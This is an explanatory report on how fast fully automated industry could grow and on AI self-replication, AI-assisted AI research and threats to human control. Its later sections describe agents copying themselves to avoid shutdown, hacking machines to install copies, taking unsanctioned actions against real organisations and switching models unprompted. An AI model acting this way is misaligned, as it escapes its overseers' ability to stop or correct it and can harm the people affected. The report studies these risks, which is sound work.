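| Cost of robots and computing | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| Harder mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in delivery and construction | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Some output goes to consumption | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

Binder expects an automated economy to fall somewhere between the last two columns. The headline figure of about a year therefore assumes that people reinvest nearly everything. If they instead consumed as much as a standard economic model predicts, doubling would take one to two years.

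Robots and data centres would make up only about 2 percent of this economy's output, most of which would be construction, machinery, metals and similar products. Binder assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and that a $425,000 share of a data centre can replace more than a hundred workers. The data-centre figure depends on an estimate of the human brain's computing power that could be wrong by a factor of 100 in either direction. In his results for emergency use, a tenfold rise in these costs would cut growth from 0.79 to 0.46 a year and lengthen the doubling time from about 10 or 11 months to 18. This contradicts his claim in the August article that such a rise would not affect growth significantly.

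The estimate is cautious in other respects, because it assumes the methods of 2017, which companies chose when labour was expensive. An automated industry would not need offices or driver's cabs. It could also use less durable equipment. In the Forethought interview *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth*, Binder explains why cheap, disposable infrastructure would suit a fast-growing economy. If the economy doubles every year, a machine that makes up 1 percent of the capital when new will make up only about 0.001 percent ten years later, so building it to last 30 years is wasteful. Older methods could also help, because the factories of 1947 used more workers but less machinery for the same output. With free labour, the American economy of that year could have grown more than twice as fast as that of 2017. Allowing for such changes, Binder puts the doubling time at four to eight months.

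### Measured and assumed

| Ingredient of Binder's estimate | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| What each industry buys | Survey data for 2017 |
| How much equipment it has, and how fast it wears out | Official estimates |
| How long factories run now | Surveys and employment data |
| How long they could run without people | Assumption |
| Robots and AI can do every necessary job | Assumption |
| Cost of robots and computing | Assumption, based on current prices and company targets |
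| Time needed to build a factory | Assumption, based on the fastest recent projects |
| Share of output that people reinvest | Assumption |

The data support the claim that existing equipment produces enough to replace itself in a year or two if nobody has to pay workers. They can't show whether equipment would produce as much without those workers, or when robots will be able to do the work. A forum user who reposted Moorhouse's interview with Binder (2026) commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible "but say very little about its likelihood". Binder accepts a version of this, saying that economists who predict slow growth are in effect predicting that full automation will not happen, and that they may be right.

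The tables also average over each sector, which can hide vitamin parts, as measuring closure by mass did for the lunar factory. For example, the machines that print the most advanced chips are a tiny share of all equipment, but they are very hard to make, and robots need chips. Binder doubts that chips would be the bottleneck, because they account for a small share of the capital and industry could start expanding chip production early, but he has not studied the question in detail.

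### Why the first doubling takes years

An economy can grow at its maximum rate only if it makes the right mix of goods, and today's economy makes too many consumer goods and services for that. Machinery is 1.1 percent of American output but would be 17 percent in the fastest-growing economy. Primary metals would rise from 0.6 to 6.7 percent, and construction from 4.7 to 19.5 percent. Existing houses and shops can't easily be converted into steelworks, and people still need most of them.

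Binder therefore modelled the transition separately, using 71 sectors and an imaginary planner who invests in whatever will speed up growth. Machinery and metals could double within months because they start so small. Electricity is already a large sector and its plants are expensive, so it would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder considers electricity a good measure of the economy's size, since everything requires energy. Robot production would go from almost nothing to tens of millions within a few years.

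At first, the boom would probably make physical goods more expensive, because investors would compete for the same machinery and construction workers. It might even draw more people into factories for a while.

The transition would be slower in practice. The planner starts on the day robots can do everything and already knows which industries to expand and which factories to build, while real investors would need time to find out what the robots could do. But companies might start building more machinery before automation was complete, so some of the change could happen earlier.

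### The last jobs that people do

In the calculations so far, people do no necessary work. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti examine what happens if some tasks resist automation, in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026). They call such tasks "weak links", because production needs all its tasks and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another. Suppose AI could do a group of tasks without any limit on speed or quantity, while everything else stayed the same. Output would rise by a factor of

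(1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ / (1 − σ))

where *s* is the share of total costs that went to those tasks, and σ measures how easily one task can substitute for another. At σ = 0 they can't substitute at all. Jones and Tonetti mostly use σ = 0.5. Software is about 2 percent of the economy, so unlimited free software would raise output by only about 2 percent. If AI took over all the thinking that people do for pay, which is perhaps a third of the economy, output would rise by 50 percent.

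Jones and Tonetti then simulate the future with a model fitted to past automation. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but so slowly that output is only 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would be without the acceleration. These numbers are uncertain. They asked ChatGPT what share of tasks machines had done at various times, and they call this the weakest part of their work. In a later draft, they also lowered their minimum estimate of how much faster machines have improved than workers, from 5 percentage points a year to 3.

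Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) discusses projections in which growth reaches 13 percent a year by 2040 in the fastest scenario. At that rate, the economy would double in a little under six years. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 percent, believing that automation will come sooner. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), Coey argues that the two camps disagree mainly because economists see weak links as serious constraints on growth.

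But the two camps also measure different things. Jones and Tonetti look at the whole economy, and their examples of work that may stay human include teaching kindergarten, playing professional sport and helping a confused dementia patient through the night. Binder looks only at physical output. Factories can multiply while people still do these jobs, so most of these examples don't affect his result. Their doubt that machines will soon rewire old buildings does affect it, because an industry that repairs its own plant would need machines that can do that kind of work.

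If people still had to do one task in 20, Binder argues, the workers freed from the other 19 could all move to it, so production could grow twentyfold before it needed more people. By then, he thinks, someone would probably have automated the last task too. Jones and Tonetti also get a twentyfold gain for an economy in which machines can do an unlimited amount of 95 percent of tasks and σ is 0.5, although no workers change tasks in their formula. After that, in their model, growth slows to the rate at which people get better at the remaining 5 percent.

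So a few tasks that are hard to automate need not prevent several rapid doublings. But Binder's reply assumes that the freed workers can do the remaining job. If that job is repairing chip-making machines, retraining a million warehouse workers for it could take years. A twentyfold increase is also only about 4.3 doublings. On Binder's timetable, the first doubling takes four years, the second takes two, and each one after that takes somewhat more than one, so people would remain necessary for roughly the first nine years.

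Jones similarly argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that growth speeds up a great deal only after machines have taken over the vast majority of the weak links. He expects the decades before full automation to look fairly ordinary, which is compatible with Binder's view of what happens afterward.

### Building time, energy and ore

A factory produces nothing while it is under construction, and this matters more in an economy that is growing fast. In the example of the plant worth 100, 70 a year is available for new and replacement equipment. If that equipment starts work τ years after the owners pay for it, the growth rate becomes the solution of

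*g* + 0.08 = 0.70 × e^(−*g*τ)

With no delay, the doubling time is 1.1 years. A one-year delay raises it to about 1.8 years, and a two-year delay to 2.3. Each year of delay adds less than a year to the doubling time because the industry can have many factories under construction at once.

Binder thinks robot crews could finish a factory in three to six months. Since a builder buys materials gradually, the average delay between buying them and finishing the factory is about half the construction time. Even if buildings took two years on average to start producing, and equipment six months, his model would give a doubling time of about 1.5 years. This assumes that mines, power stations and chip plants could all keep to such schedules.

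Energy is a stricter limit. In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder starts from energy payback time, the time a power source needs to produce as much energy as it took to build. If a solar panel takes 100 megajoules to make and produces 10 a day, its payback time is ten days. An economy that runs on such panels can't grow by more than a tenth a day, even if nothing else limits its growth. Today's panels have a payback time of about a year.

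Fossil fuels allow faster growth at first, but building an economy four times the size of today's would largely use up the world's oil. Coal is plentiful, but burning that much would do enormous damage to the climate. In Binder's model, using solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, raises the doubling time from 0.9 to 1.5 years, not counting delays. Using nuclear power raises it to 1.4 years. The solar figure is probably too low, because four hours of storage isn't enough to power a solar grid through the night.

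Binder also designed a solar grid meant to last only one year, using the thinnest panels and wires that would work. He calculates that the grid and the factories that make it could double every ten days to a month. The result shows that physics doesn't fix the energy limit at a year. But nobody has built such a grid, the design relies on a type of solar cell that nobody yet makes on a large scale, and the rest of the economy might not keep up.

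Minerals are a smaller problem, at least for the first few doublings. Copper is probably the scarcest metal relative to demand, as it was on the Moon. By the time the economy had grown tenfold, miners would be digging ore with around 0.15 percent copper. Below about 0.1 percent, the metal is bound up in ordinary rock, and extracting it may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium could replace copper in most wiring, though, and both aluminium and iron are abundant.

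The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to Explosive Growth* objects that the world can't produce 30 times as much as it does now because it doesn't have enough of the resources it currently uses. There certainly isn't enough oil. But growing thirtyfold takes almost five doublings, so the objection bears more on how long growth can last than on how fast it can start. Industry could also switch to other materials along the way.

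### Buyers, savers and governments

A fully automated industry could run short of demand. RepRap printers stopped multiplying quickly because few people wanted to make another, and UBTECH can already make more humanoids than it sells. Binder points out that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output. Meeting that demand would take three or four doublings. After that, much of the demand would have to come from new kinds of goods, or from companies and governments that wanted to outgrow their rivals.

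Such rivalry could push countries to reinvest heavily. If two countries start out equal, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first will have about twice the industry of the second after two years at Binder's growth rates. But reinvesting half would still double output and consumption every 20 months, and people might well settle for that.

The reinvestment Binder assumes needs a source of money as well as machines. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, point out that workers' savings now finance part of the investment in automation, so automation could destroy some of its own funding if it cut wages too soon. They define "breakaway" as the point where savings from the income of machines and AI are enough to pay for further automation. An economy could be technically able to replicate its machines before it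 reached this point. Their model is purely theoretical and doesn't estimate when breakaway might happen.

Governments could slow the process or forbid it. Binder agrees that regulation will delay automation but doubts that it can stop it. He argues that an automated industry could grow almost anywhere, and that any country that allowed one would soon be far richer than those that didn't. The temptation would therefore last until some government gave in.

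This argument is stronger for a country that already has most of an industrial economy. A small state that welcomed the robots would first have to import chips, precision gearboxes and machine tools, and the countries that make them could refuse to sell. If they did, Binder's growth rates would not apply until the state could make these goods itself.

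## AI programs that copy themselves and AI that builds AI

An automated industry would need AI capable of running it, and enough copies of that AI to direct every mine, power station and factory. AI systems might help to supply both. A system can start another copy of itself, which is self-replication and provides more of the same ability. It can also help people design and train a better system, which is a production loop but not self-replication, because the new system isn't a copy. People often confuse the two, perhaps partly because Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published warnings about both in 2026. Its warning about AI building AI came in June, and its warning about AI copying itself came in October.

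### What a copy needs

A large language model consists mainly of its weights, billions of numbers set during training. To do anything beyond producing text, it needs a second program, called scaffolding, which passes the model's output to a computer as commands and returns the results. A model with scaffolding is usually called an agent. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides an agent's self-replication into four parts: obtaining the weights, obtaining computers, getting the copy to run on them, and keeping it running there.

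Whether an agent can copy its model depends largely on whether the developer publishes the weights. OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their main models on servers they control, so an agent that uses one of these models can normally copy its scaffolding but not the model, which is a "vitamin part", a component the agent needs but cannot reproduce. The original and the copy then send requests to the same server, and both stop if the company switches it off. Meta, Alibaba and others publish the weights of some models, and an agent can copy these like any other file.

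The file is large, though. A model with 70 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 140 gigabytes, around a million times the size that Freitas and Merkle thought was enough to describe a typical replicator. Sending the file takes about 19 minutes at one gigabit per second and more than 15 hours at 20 megabits per second. The receiving computer also needs enough fast memory to hold the weights, which rules out most home computers unless someone first compresses the model.

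### The Fudan tests

Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai ran the best-known tests. In *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) tested agents built on two models with published weights, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, each with about 70 billion weights. They told each agent to replicate itself on the computer it was already using and then did not intervene. A trial succeeded if a separate, working copy was running at the end. The Qwen agent succeeded in nine of ten trials and the Llama agent in five.

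Neither model refused. In three trials, the Llama agent never worked out what copying itself involved, and it once started a dummy server instead of the model. Another trial failed when an agent suspected a conflict between programs and shut down its own model.

These rates are rough because each comes from only ten trials. Five successes out of ten are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 20 to 80 percent. But the results show that the agents could do it.

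The researchers also told agents to pass the instruction on to their copies, and some of the copies then made copies of their own. The makers of the budding robots have not yet attempted a second generation. In a different test, the researchers added code that caught the shutdown signal and told the agent to copy itself first. The agent followed this instruction, and a copy survived the shutdown.

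In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) tested 32 models on a harder task. The copy had to run in a separate container, a walled-off part of a computer that behaves much like another machine. The agent received a password for the container and had to log in, transfer its files, install missing software, and start both the model and the scaffolding. The researchers deliberately left some of the required software off the list the agent could consult.

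Eleven of the 32 agents copied themselves successfully at least once in ten trials, and two of them succeeded seven times. An agent whose model had 14 billion weights, small enough to run on a good personal computer, succeeded three times. In one successful run of 32 steps, the agent started with a vague three-part plan and filled in the details as it explored its own files. The time limit was two hours for models with more than 30 billion weights and 40 minutes for the rest.

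More capable models generally did better. Every agent that succeeded used a model that scored above 39 on LiveBench, a general test of ability, and Pan and colleagues describe this score as a threshold. Ten trials are too few to locate a threshold precisely, because an agent with a 10% chance of success in each trial would still fail all ten about a third of the time.

### The dispute over what they showed

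OpenAI and Google DeepMind had tested their own models and concluded that they could complete only a few of the tasks needed for self-replication. Pan and colleagues replied that the companies' tests had not shown everything the models could do. The Fudan scaffolding made the model plan three steps ahead and state what it still lacked, and it worked with models that ranked below OpenAI's and Google's on public tests. The companies had published too little about their own scaffolding for anyone to check Pan and colleagues' explanation.

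The tests also measured different things. The companies set separate tasks, such as installing a different, smaller model on a rented computer. The Fudan agents had to copy themselves from beginning to end, which is a better test of replication. However, *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026), from the American group Palisade Research, points out that the Fudan researchers had already given the agents the weights, a suitable computer and the password. An agent could therefore pass Fudan's test without being able to obtain a computer for itself.

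The Fudan results show that current AI can run a copy of itself, but they don't show that an agent could spread on its own. Calling the result a crossed "red line", a limit that several international statements say AI should not pass, makes it sound more like an escape than it was.

The 2025 paper also claims that an agent copied itself without an explicit instruction. While working on an unrelated task, the agent found signs that people intended to shut it down, and it copied itself to another machine so that it could continue towards its long-term goal. AISI later wrote that there was not yet evidence of models trying to replicate spontaneously. Both statements can be true only if copying in a staged setting doesn't count as spontaneous. The Fudan researchers had built a setting in which copying was a sensible way to reach the goal, so the result is only weak evidence of how often an agent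 in ordinary use would do the same.

Differing definitions add to the confusion. AISI defines self-replication as a model creating copies of itself without an explicit prompt, which would exclude nearly all of Fudan's successes. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to deploy a complete working replica on other machines without human supervision. In one of its scenarios, agents must keep a service running while an automated process repeatedly removes parts of it. Online services routinely start more copies when demand rises, so copying in that scenario may just be good work. It becomes a problem when the agent ignores a limit on the computers it can use or an instruction not to multiply.

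### RepliBench and the 2026 results

AISI's benchmark RepliBench tests more of the steps that Fudan's researchers did for their agents. Its 20 tasks include passing the identity checks that financial services require and renting a cloud company's computers. On 11 of these tasks, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. By summer 2025, two models were succeeding more than 60 percent of the time.

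The best models did well at obtaining money and computers, but worse at getting a copy onto those computers and keeping their access. AISI judged at the time that real-world success was unlikely, because an agent would have to complete all the steps in sequence, unnoticed. If an agent had, for example, a 60 percent chance at each of the four parts, and any failure ended the attempt, it would complete all four only about 13 percent of the time. RepliBench's tasks are also simplified, and AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* adds that even a perfect score would not prove that a model could replicate, or that it would try.

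AISI's assessment covers models released up to October 2025, and later evidence is more worrying. In May 2026, Palisade Research reported in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* that agents in its tests had broken into other computers and installed working copies of a model. In some cases, those copies then did the same.

On 12 October 2026 Anthropic said that small models might be months away from spreading across cheap internet-connected devices without human help. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, models with fewer than 30 billion weights could do individual steps of self-replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in tests from which Anthropic had removed some of the security. The company said that if small models kept improving at their past rate,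 they could replicate on their own by the end of 2026, though probably slowly.

Geo.tv's *Anthropic warns rogue AI could hijack internet, become impossible to shut down* (2026) collects reactions from experts. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found the work interesting but saw "more than a hint of vendor exaggeration". Zhengxiong Li, a computer scientist at the University of Colorado Denver, was troubled by the idea of a program that could improvise new ways to break into devices as it spread. An ordinary computer worm can use only the methods its author gave it. Jessica Ji of Georgetown University thought the possibility was reasonable to consider but warned against treating it as a prediction.

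Martin is right that simplified tests don't amount to a crisis. But the trend from 2023 to 2026 is steep. The remaining difficulty is reliability over a long sequence of steps, and AI has been improving fast at that.

### Has an agent copied itself outside a test?

There is no clear public evidence that an AI program has copied itself without authorisation. Financial Express' *Anthropic warns small AI models may soon self-replicate on smart home devices* reports that, according to Anthropic, no fully autonomous "rogue replicator" existed in October 2026. That doesn't rule out lesser cases, such as an agent that starts a single unauthorised copy of itself.

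In several incidents in 2026, agents acted outside their instructions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes one from July, in which AISI ran a cyber security challenge 122 times using several models with internet access. In 10 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it. Such incidents show that agents can exceed their limits, but an attack on a system isn't evidence that the agent installed a copy of itself there.

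Collins (2026), in *Irregular AI lab spots agents switching models without humans instruction*, reported that the testing lab Irregular found agents that switched to a different underlying model without any human instruction. The model changed, but the scaffolding and the task continued. Whether the result was the same agent depends on which part we identify with the agent, so anyone writing a rule against self-copying would have to decide whether it covers the weights, the scaffolding or both.

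### Training an offspring

A copied model is identical to the original, so copying alone can't improve it. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (2026) explores a different route, in which a model has a computer train an offspring. A model can't normally read its own weights, so it has to write a "genome" containing the code that defines the offspring's structure, the code that trains it, and the text it learns from. The offspring must then write out the genome itself.

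Like von Neumann's tape, the genome is both read as instructions and copied for the next generation. Copying a file of weights is simpler because it needs only something like von Neumann's copier, but a genome can change between generations, which would allow evolution.

The models in the experiments have between about 10,000 and 1.2 million weights, which is small enough to train a new model for every generation. Fudan's model, with 14 billion weights, was more than 10,000 times as large as the biggest of these. Training a model of that size from scratch takes far more computing than copying it, and training one of the leading models takes a large data centre.

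### What the companies say

At the leading companies, people still direct the training of new models, while AI does a growing share of the work. The possible end point is "recursive self-improvement", which Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026) describes as AI systems that build, test and improve themselves. Jungco's *Anthropic Warning* (2026) notes that AI systems were not yet building their own successors when Anthropic published its warning in June.

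Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic warns AI self improvement could end in lost human control* reports that Claude writes more than 80 percent of the code that Anthropic adds to its own software, up from a few percent before February 2025. Like RepRap's printed share, this figure depends on what people count. It counts lines, so a thousand lines of routine code add more to it than ten lines that contain a new idea, and it leaves out choosing experiments and interpreting their results.

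In September 2026 Anthropic published an index intended to measure the research itself. According to the index, Claude "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised the work Claude led. Anthropic also used its own models to rate the work, so the result would be too high if Claude overrates its own work. The index is a more relevant measure than a count of code, but someone outside the company needs to check a rise this fast.

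OpenAI also said that month that, by its own measurements, it had developed an "automated research intern", a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and directed the work. OpenAI aims to have a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028.

### Why a large share need not mean runaway progress

Suppose that the 26 percent of work led by Claude took no time, while people did the other 74 percent as before. Research would then go 1 / 0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. The true gain is smaller, since Claude and its supervisors both take some time. If the share were 80 percent, the same calculation would make research five times as fast. As with Jones and Tonetti's weak links, most of the speed-up would come after most of the work was automated.

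Research also needs experiments. If half of a project's time is spent waiting for computers to train and test models, AI that did all the thinking instantly would only double the project's speed, unless it found ways to learn as much from fewer or smaller experiments. More researchers, human or artificial, would soon compete for the same chips.

Even a large speed-up might not continue to grow. Suppose the next model takes 12 months to develop, and each new model cuts the time for the following one by a fifth. The models would take 12, 9.6, 7.7 months and so on, and infinitely many would fit into five years. But if each improvement is also 25 percent harder to find than the last, the two effects cancel and every model takes 12 months. The companies' figures measure only how much AI helps, which isn't enough to tell whether progress will keep accelerating.

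Direct evidence of what AI can do alone is mixed. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed successfully had needed human intervention. In July, Kirgis and colleagues described two case studies in which agents worked on research questions from unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases can't settle much, but they suggest that AI finds it easier to write working code than to reach conclusions that experts accept.

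AI's skills are improving quickly. Open Magazine's *Anthropic Warns AI Could Soon Design Its Own Successor, Raising Control Concerns* reports the company's estimate that the length of task AI can finish alone doubles about every four months, which would let AI complete tasks in 2027 that take a person weeks. This is a good reason to expect AI to do more of the research, but it doesn't show that AI's own contribution is driving the trend, because companies have also been buying more computers and hiring more people. Some critics were not convinced by Anthropic's June warning, according to the headline of Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*.

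Current evidence suggests that AI is speeding up AI development, but only to a limited extent. The human share of the work seems to have shrunk considerably in six months, so there is little reason to assume it will always limit the pace.

### How software copying differs from making robots

| | Agent that copies itself (Fudan, 2025) | AI that helps build a better model | Humanoids on the line at Liuzhou |
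|---|---|---|---|
| What is copied | Weights and scaffolding, exactly | Nothing exactly; the new model has new weights | The robot's design, in new parts |
| Inputs | A computer, a password and the agent's own files | Data, researchers and large numbers of chips | Motors, gearboxes, chips and more than 2,000 screws |
| Direction | People gave the order; the agent worked out the steps | People set priorities and supervise | People, with scheduling software |
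| Time | Under two hours | Depends on both research and training | One robot every ten minutes at full speed, with over four hours of tests for each |
| Can the result repeat the process? | Some copies did in the simpler 2024 test, on instruction | It can help with the next model | Only in a plant with staff and suppliers |

Software can also be copied far more accurately than robots can. A computer can check every bit of a 140-gigabyte file, whereas the operator of the budding robots had to judge by eye whether two modules had joined. Agility's planned staffing works out to 170 hours of labour per humanoid, and copying software requires nothing comparable.

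Agents can keep multiplying at this speed only while there are enough computers to run them. If an agent and all its copies replicated every two hours, there would be 4,096 of them after a day, each needing at least one powerful processor. The Fudan researchers' machine had eight processors. They assigned seven to the original and one to the copy, which left none for another copy. An agent might seize computers that people already use, as Anthropic supposed in its October warning, or compress itself to run on fewer processors. Either would allow more copies, but they would still run on machines that people had made.

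Because software can be copied cheaply, a robot workforce could improve much faster than it grows. A company that wants a thousand skilled robots has to build a thousand bodies, but it needs to develop the control software only once. If a better AI model came out later, the company could install it in all the robots it had already sold, provided their computers could run it.

Like von Neumann's robot, a self-copying agent supplies the information for its copy but not the parts. AI that helps design its successor adds new information and might also design better chips, but someone still has to make them. For now, people own and run the plants that make chips, and both kinds of AI growth depend on those plants' output.

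## Whether self-expanding production would weaken human control

Robots and AI programs depend on mines, chip plants and power stations that people run. Some researchers think this dependence protects the public, because anyone who wants to use machines against the public needs many other people's help. If industry could expand without workers, that protection would disappear. The argument has five steps, some with much better evidence than others.

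| Step in the argument | Evidence in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Machines and AI systems need human labour at many points | Observed |
| Workers can refuse, which limits whoever is in charge | Observed in some places and periods, absent in others |
| Someone has a reason to automate every one of these jobs | Observed for many jobs, a forecast for the rest |
| If machines did all the jobs, production could grow without human cooperation | Calculated from data on existing industry, never observed |
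| Whoever directed this production might not answer to the public | A forecast, with oil states as a partial precedent |

Unlike grey goo, the machines in this argument could stay on their sites and do exactly what their owners want.

It also matters who has control. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop the machines. If a single ruler commanded all the machines, they would still be under human control in that sense, but nearly everyone would have lost their share of it.

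### Work that people can refuse

Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, writes in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, that food production would still fall to zero if everyone stopped doing farm work, just as it would have a thousand years ago. Tractors and combine harvesters let each farmer produce far more, but they would stand idle without farmers. Cotra thinks every major sector of the economy depends on human workers in the same way.

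The need for workers can restrain the powerful. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) point out in *AI-Enabled Coups* that even dictators need soldiers, civil servants and a workforce. In March 1920, for example, right-wing troops seized Berlin in the Kapp Putsch. Civil servants would not carry out the new government's orders, workers went on a general strike, and the coup collapsed within days.

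Rulers have often depended on workers without giving them any power. Plantation owners relied on slaves, and the Soviet Union ran mines with prisoners. Workers have leverage only if they can refuse together and their employer can't easily force or replace them. For much of history workers had little leverage, so automation would remove a check on rulers and employers that has been strong only in some societies.

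Binder compares a fully automated country with an oil state. Governments have always needed citizens as taxpayers and soldiers, and he thinks this need has helped keep them accountable. Rulers funded by oil can ignore their people, and often do. He writes that full automation could put every state in the same position.

*Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on the use of AI, makes the same comparison. A government that raised its money from AI instead of wages would have less reason to look after its citizens. The paper gives Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman as examples and claims that most of their people live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, whose governments spend heavily on their citizens but give them little say in how the country is run. These two countries better illustrate a different danger, that people can live comfortably without much power.

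Oil money does not always have this effect. Norway was a democracy before it found large oil fields in 1969, and it has remained one. However, no country has yet been through what Binder describes. Most Norwegian adults still work and pay tax, so Norway's example doesn't show whether a democracy would last if its government needed nobody's labour. Saudi Arabia's doesn't either, since its rulers still need soldiers, engineers and millions of foreign workers.

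### Cotra's self-sufficient AI

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone for the point at which AI would no longer need people. Her post in Planned Obsolescence defines a self-sufficient AI population as a set of AI systems, together with the chips, robots, factories and power plants they need, that could keep making copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Butler's machines, by contrast, needed humans to reproduce.

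Such a population would have to keep itself running, which would mean repairing and eventually replacing the power plants, buildings and chips. It would also have to grow. At first the AI systems might fit more copies onto existing chips by making their software more efficient. Once they had exhausted those efficiency gains, they would need robots to mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch chips, and build data centres and power plants. Over longer periods they would have to find new materials and energy sources, cope with pollution from their own industry, and prepare for dangers such as solar storms that damage electrical grids.

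Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI covers what AI is doing in the economy as well as what it can do. Suppose AI could run robots that maintain power plants, but people still did the maintenance. If those people died, the AI might not be able to build and deploy enough robots before the grid failed, so it would not yet be self-sufficient. Cotra expects the gap between having the ability and using it to last no more than a couple of years, because AI companies and their suppliers would automate as soon as they could.

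She thinks a self-sufficient AI population might exist within five years and more likely than not will exist within ten, by early 2036. She also expects a period when nobody can be sure whether it exists, because people will still do scattered jobs of unclear importance.

Cotra's later post offers a way to describe that period, based on how much output would fall if all the people in a sector stopped working. Today it would fall by 100 percent. She uses "adequacy" for the point where the loss first drops below 100 percent, even if machines alone could produce only 1 percent of normal output. At "parity", losing the AI would reduce output more than losing the people. At "supremacy", removing the people would raise output. Chess has already reached supremacy, since a person who tries to help a modern chess program makes it play worse.

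Cotra thinks AI research might reach adequacy within a couple of years, parity a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. She expects the resulting AI to learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. Automating the production of AI, from mines to data centres, would then mainly require building enough robots and installing the AI in enough places. Her date for factories therefore depends heavily on her dates for software, and both would slip if AI-led research turned out to need many slow experiments.

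### The debate with Timothy B. Lee

In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a discussion in the magazine Asterisk, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee disagree by decades about when AI will become self-sufficient. Lee, a journalist who has written for years about self-driving cars and other robots, puts the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10 percent. His median estimate is 50 years, and he thinks there is a 10 or 20 percent chance that it never happens.

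Lee's main reason is that machines in the physical world take longer to spread than people expect. Six years before the discussion, he went to see Starship's delivery robots at George Mason University. They were simple boxes on wheels that brought people lunch at four miles an hour, and they worked so well that he thought they would soon be everywhere. The company has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. He isn't sure why, since they needed no major breakthrough, but he suspects that repairs, human labour and thin profits all played a part.

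Cotra thinks it is mostly their "brains" that hold humanoid robots back. If so, better software could quickly make existing bodies useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand has many touch sensors and can pick up an object without crushing it, and a human body can work for decades. A prototype robot might run for an hour or two on a battery and need repair after a few days. Lee expects that going from a good prototype to 100 million or a billion cheap, durable robots will take 10 to 20 years.

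The number of robots is probably not the main obstacle. According to Epoch AI's study, the industry could be making as many as 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030 if demand surged. Manufacturers would have built about 190 million by the end of 2035 if output then doubled every year, or about 50 million if it doubled every two years. So they could reach even Lee's figure of 100 million by Cotra's date, but only if output grew very fast.

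Durability is a bigger problem. Suppose each robot breaks down once a week and another robot needs four hours to repair it. If robots work 140 hours a week, repairs take only about 3 percent of their time, which an automated industry could easily spare. But if each repair uses up a gearbox, a robot will need 52 a year, more than twice as many as the 22 in a typical humanoid. Most gearbox production would then go to spare parts. Cheap robots that break often are therefore useful only if their parts last or are easy to make.

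Lee also doubts that AI would know enough to run everything. If all the semiconductor industry's employees disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained, he thinks it could take everyone else decades to restart the plants, because thousands of people in Taiwan know things about particular machines that nobody has written down. Cotra answers that companies will train AI on this work because it is profitable, and that a sufficiently intelligent AI could learn the rest by reading and experimenting.

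Cotra's reply works best if AI takes over the chip plants while their staff are still there to teach it. An AI population that had to learn chip-making after everyone had died would have to do so before its existing chips wore out, while also keeping the power on. It therefore matters more whether companies automate the difficult jobs in advance than whether AI could eventually learn them.

Companies might have little reason to automate every job in the supply chain. Lee asks whether chip plants would run much faster without their workers. If they wouldn't, the company would save only the wages. Cotra answers that demand for AI chips is outgrowing what TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of them, can supply, and that a shortage of trained people makes it harder to build plants elsewhere. Automating the work would then allow companies to build more plants. This is a good reason to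 automate chip-making, but a weaker one to automate thousands of small jobs further up the supply chain, which Cotra expects general-purpose robots to do.

Lee expects specialised machines to do 95 to 99 percent of many jobs and people to do the rest. Paying someone to set a box of parts beside a robot will often be cheaper than buying a robot that can walk. A company that only wants to save money may never automate the remaining work. But a government that fears strikes or sanctions, or an AI system with the goal of surviving without people, would have other reasons to do so.

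Cotra also thinks very intelligent AI might direct laboratory research that produces tiny, partly biological machines able to replicate, without relying on humanoids. Lee accepts that this could happen but thinks it might take decades. Nobody has built anything like Drexler's assembler, so there is little evidence either way.

### How many people would AI still need?

Cotra guesses that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AI systems, and Lee doesn't dispute it. She thinks the number deserves close attention because human control could weaken long before the number reached zero. If AI systems needed only a few thousand people, they could rely on people they had coerced or who were willing to help.

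Lee thinks it will stay much higher than that for a long time. The remaining jobs will be scattered around the world, in mines, forests and crawl spaces, and up telephone poles. If an industry needs metal from a mine in Chile, somebody has to be at that mine to do the 1 percent of the work that robots can't.

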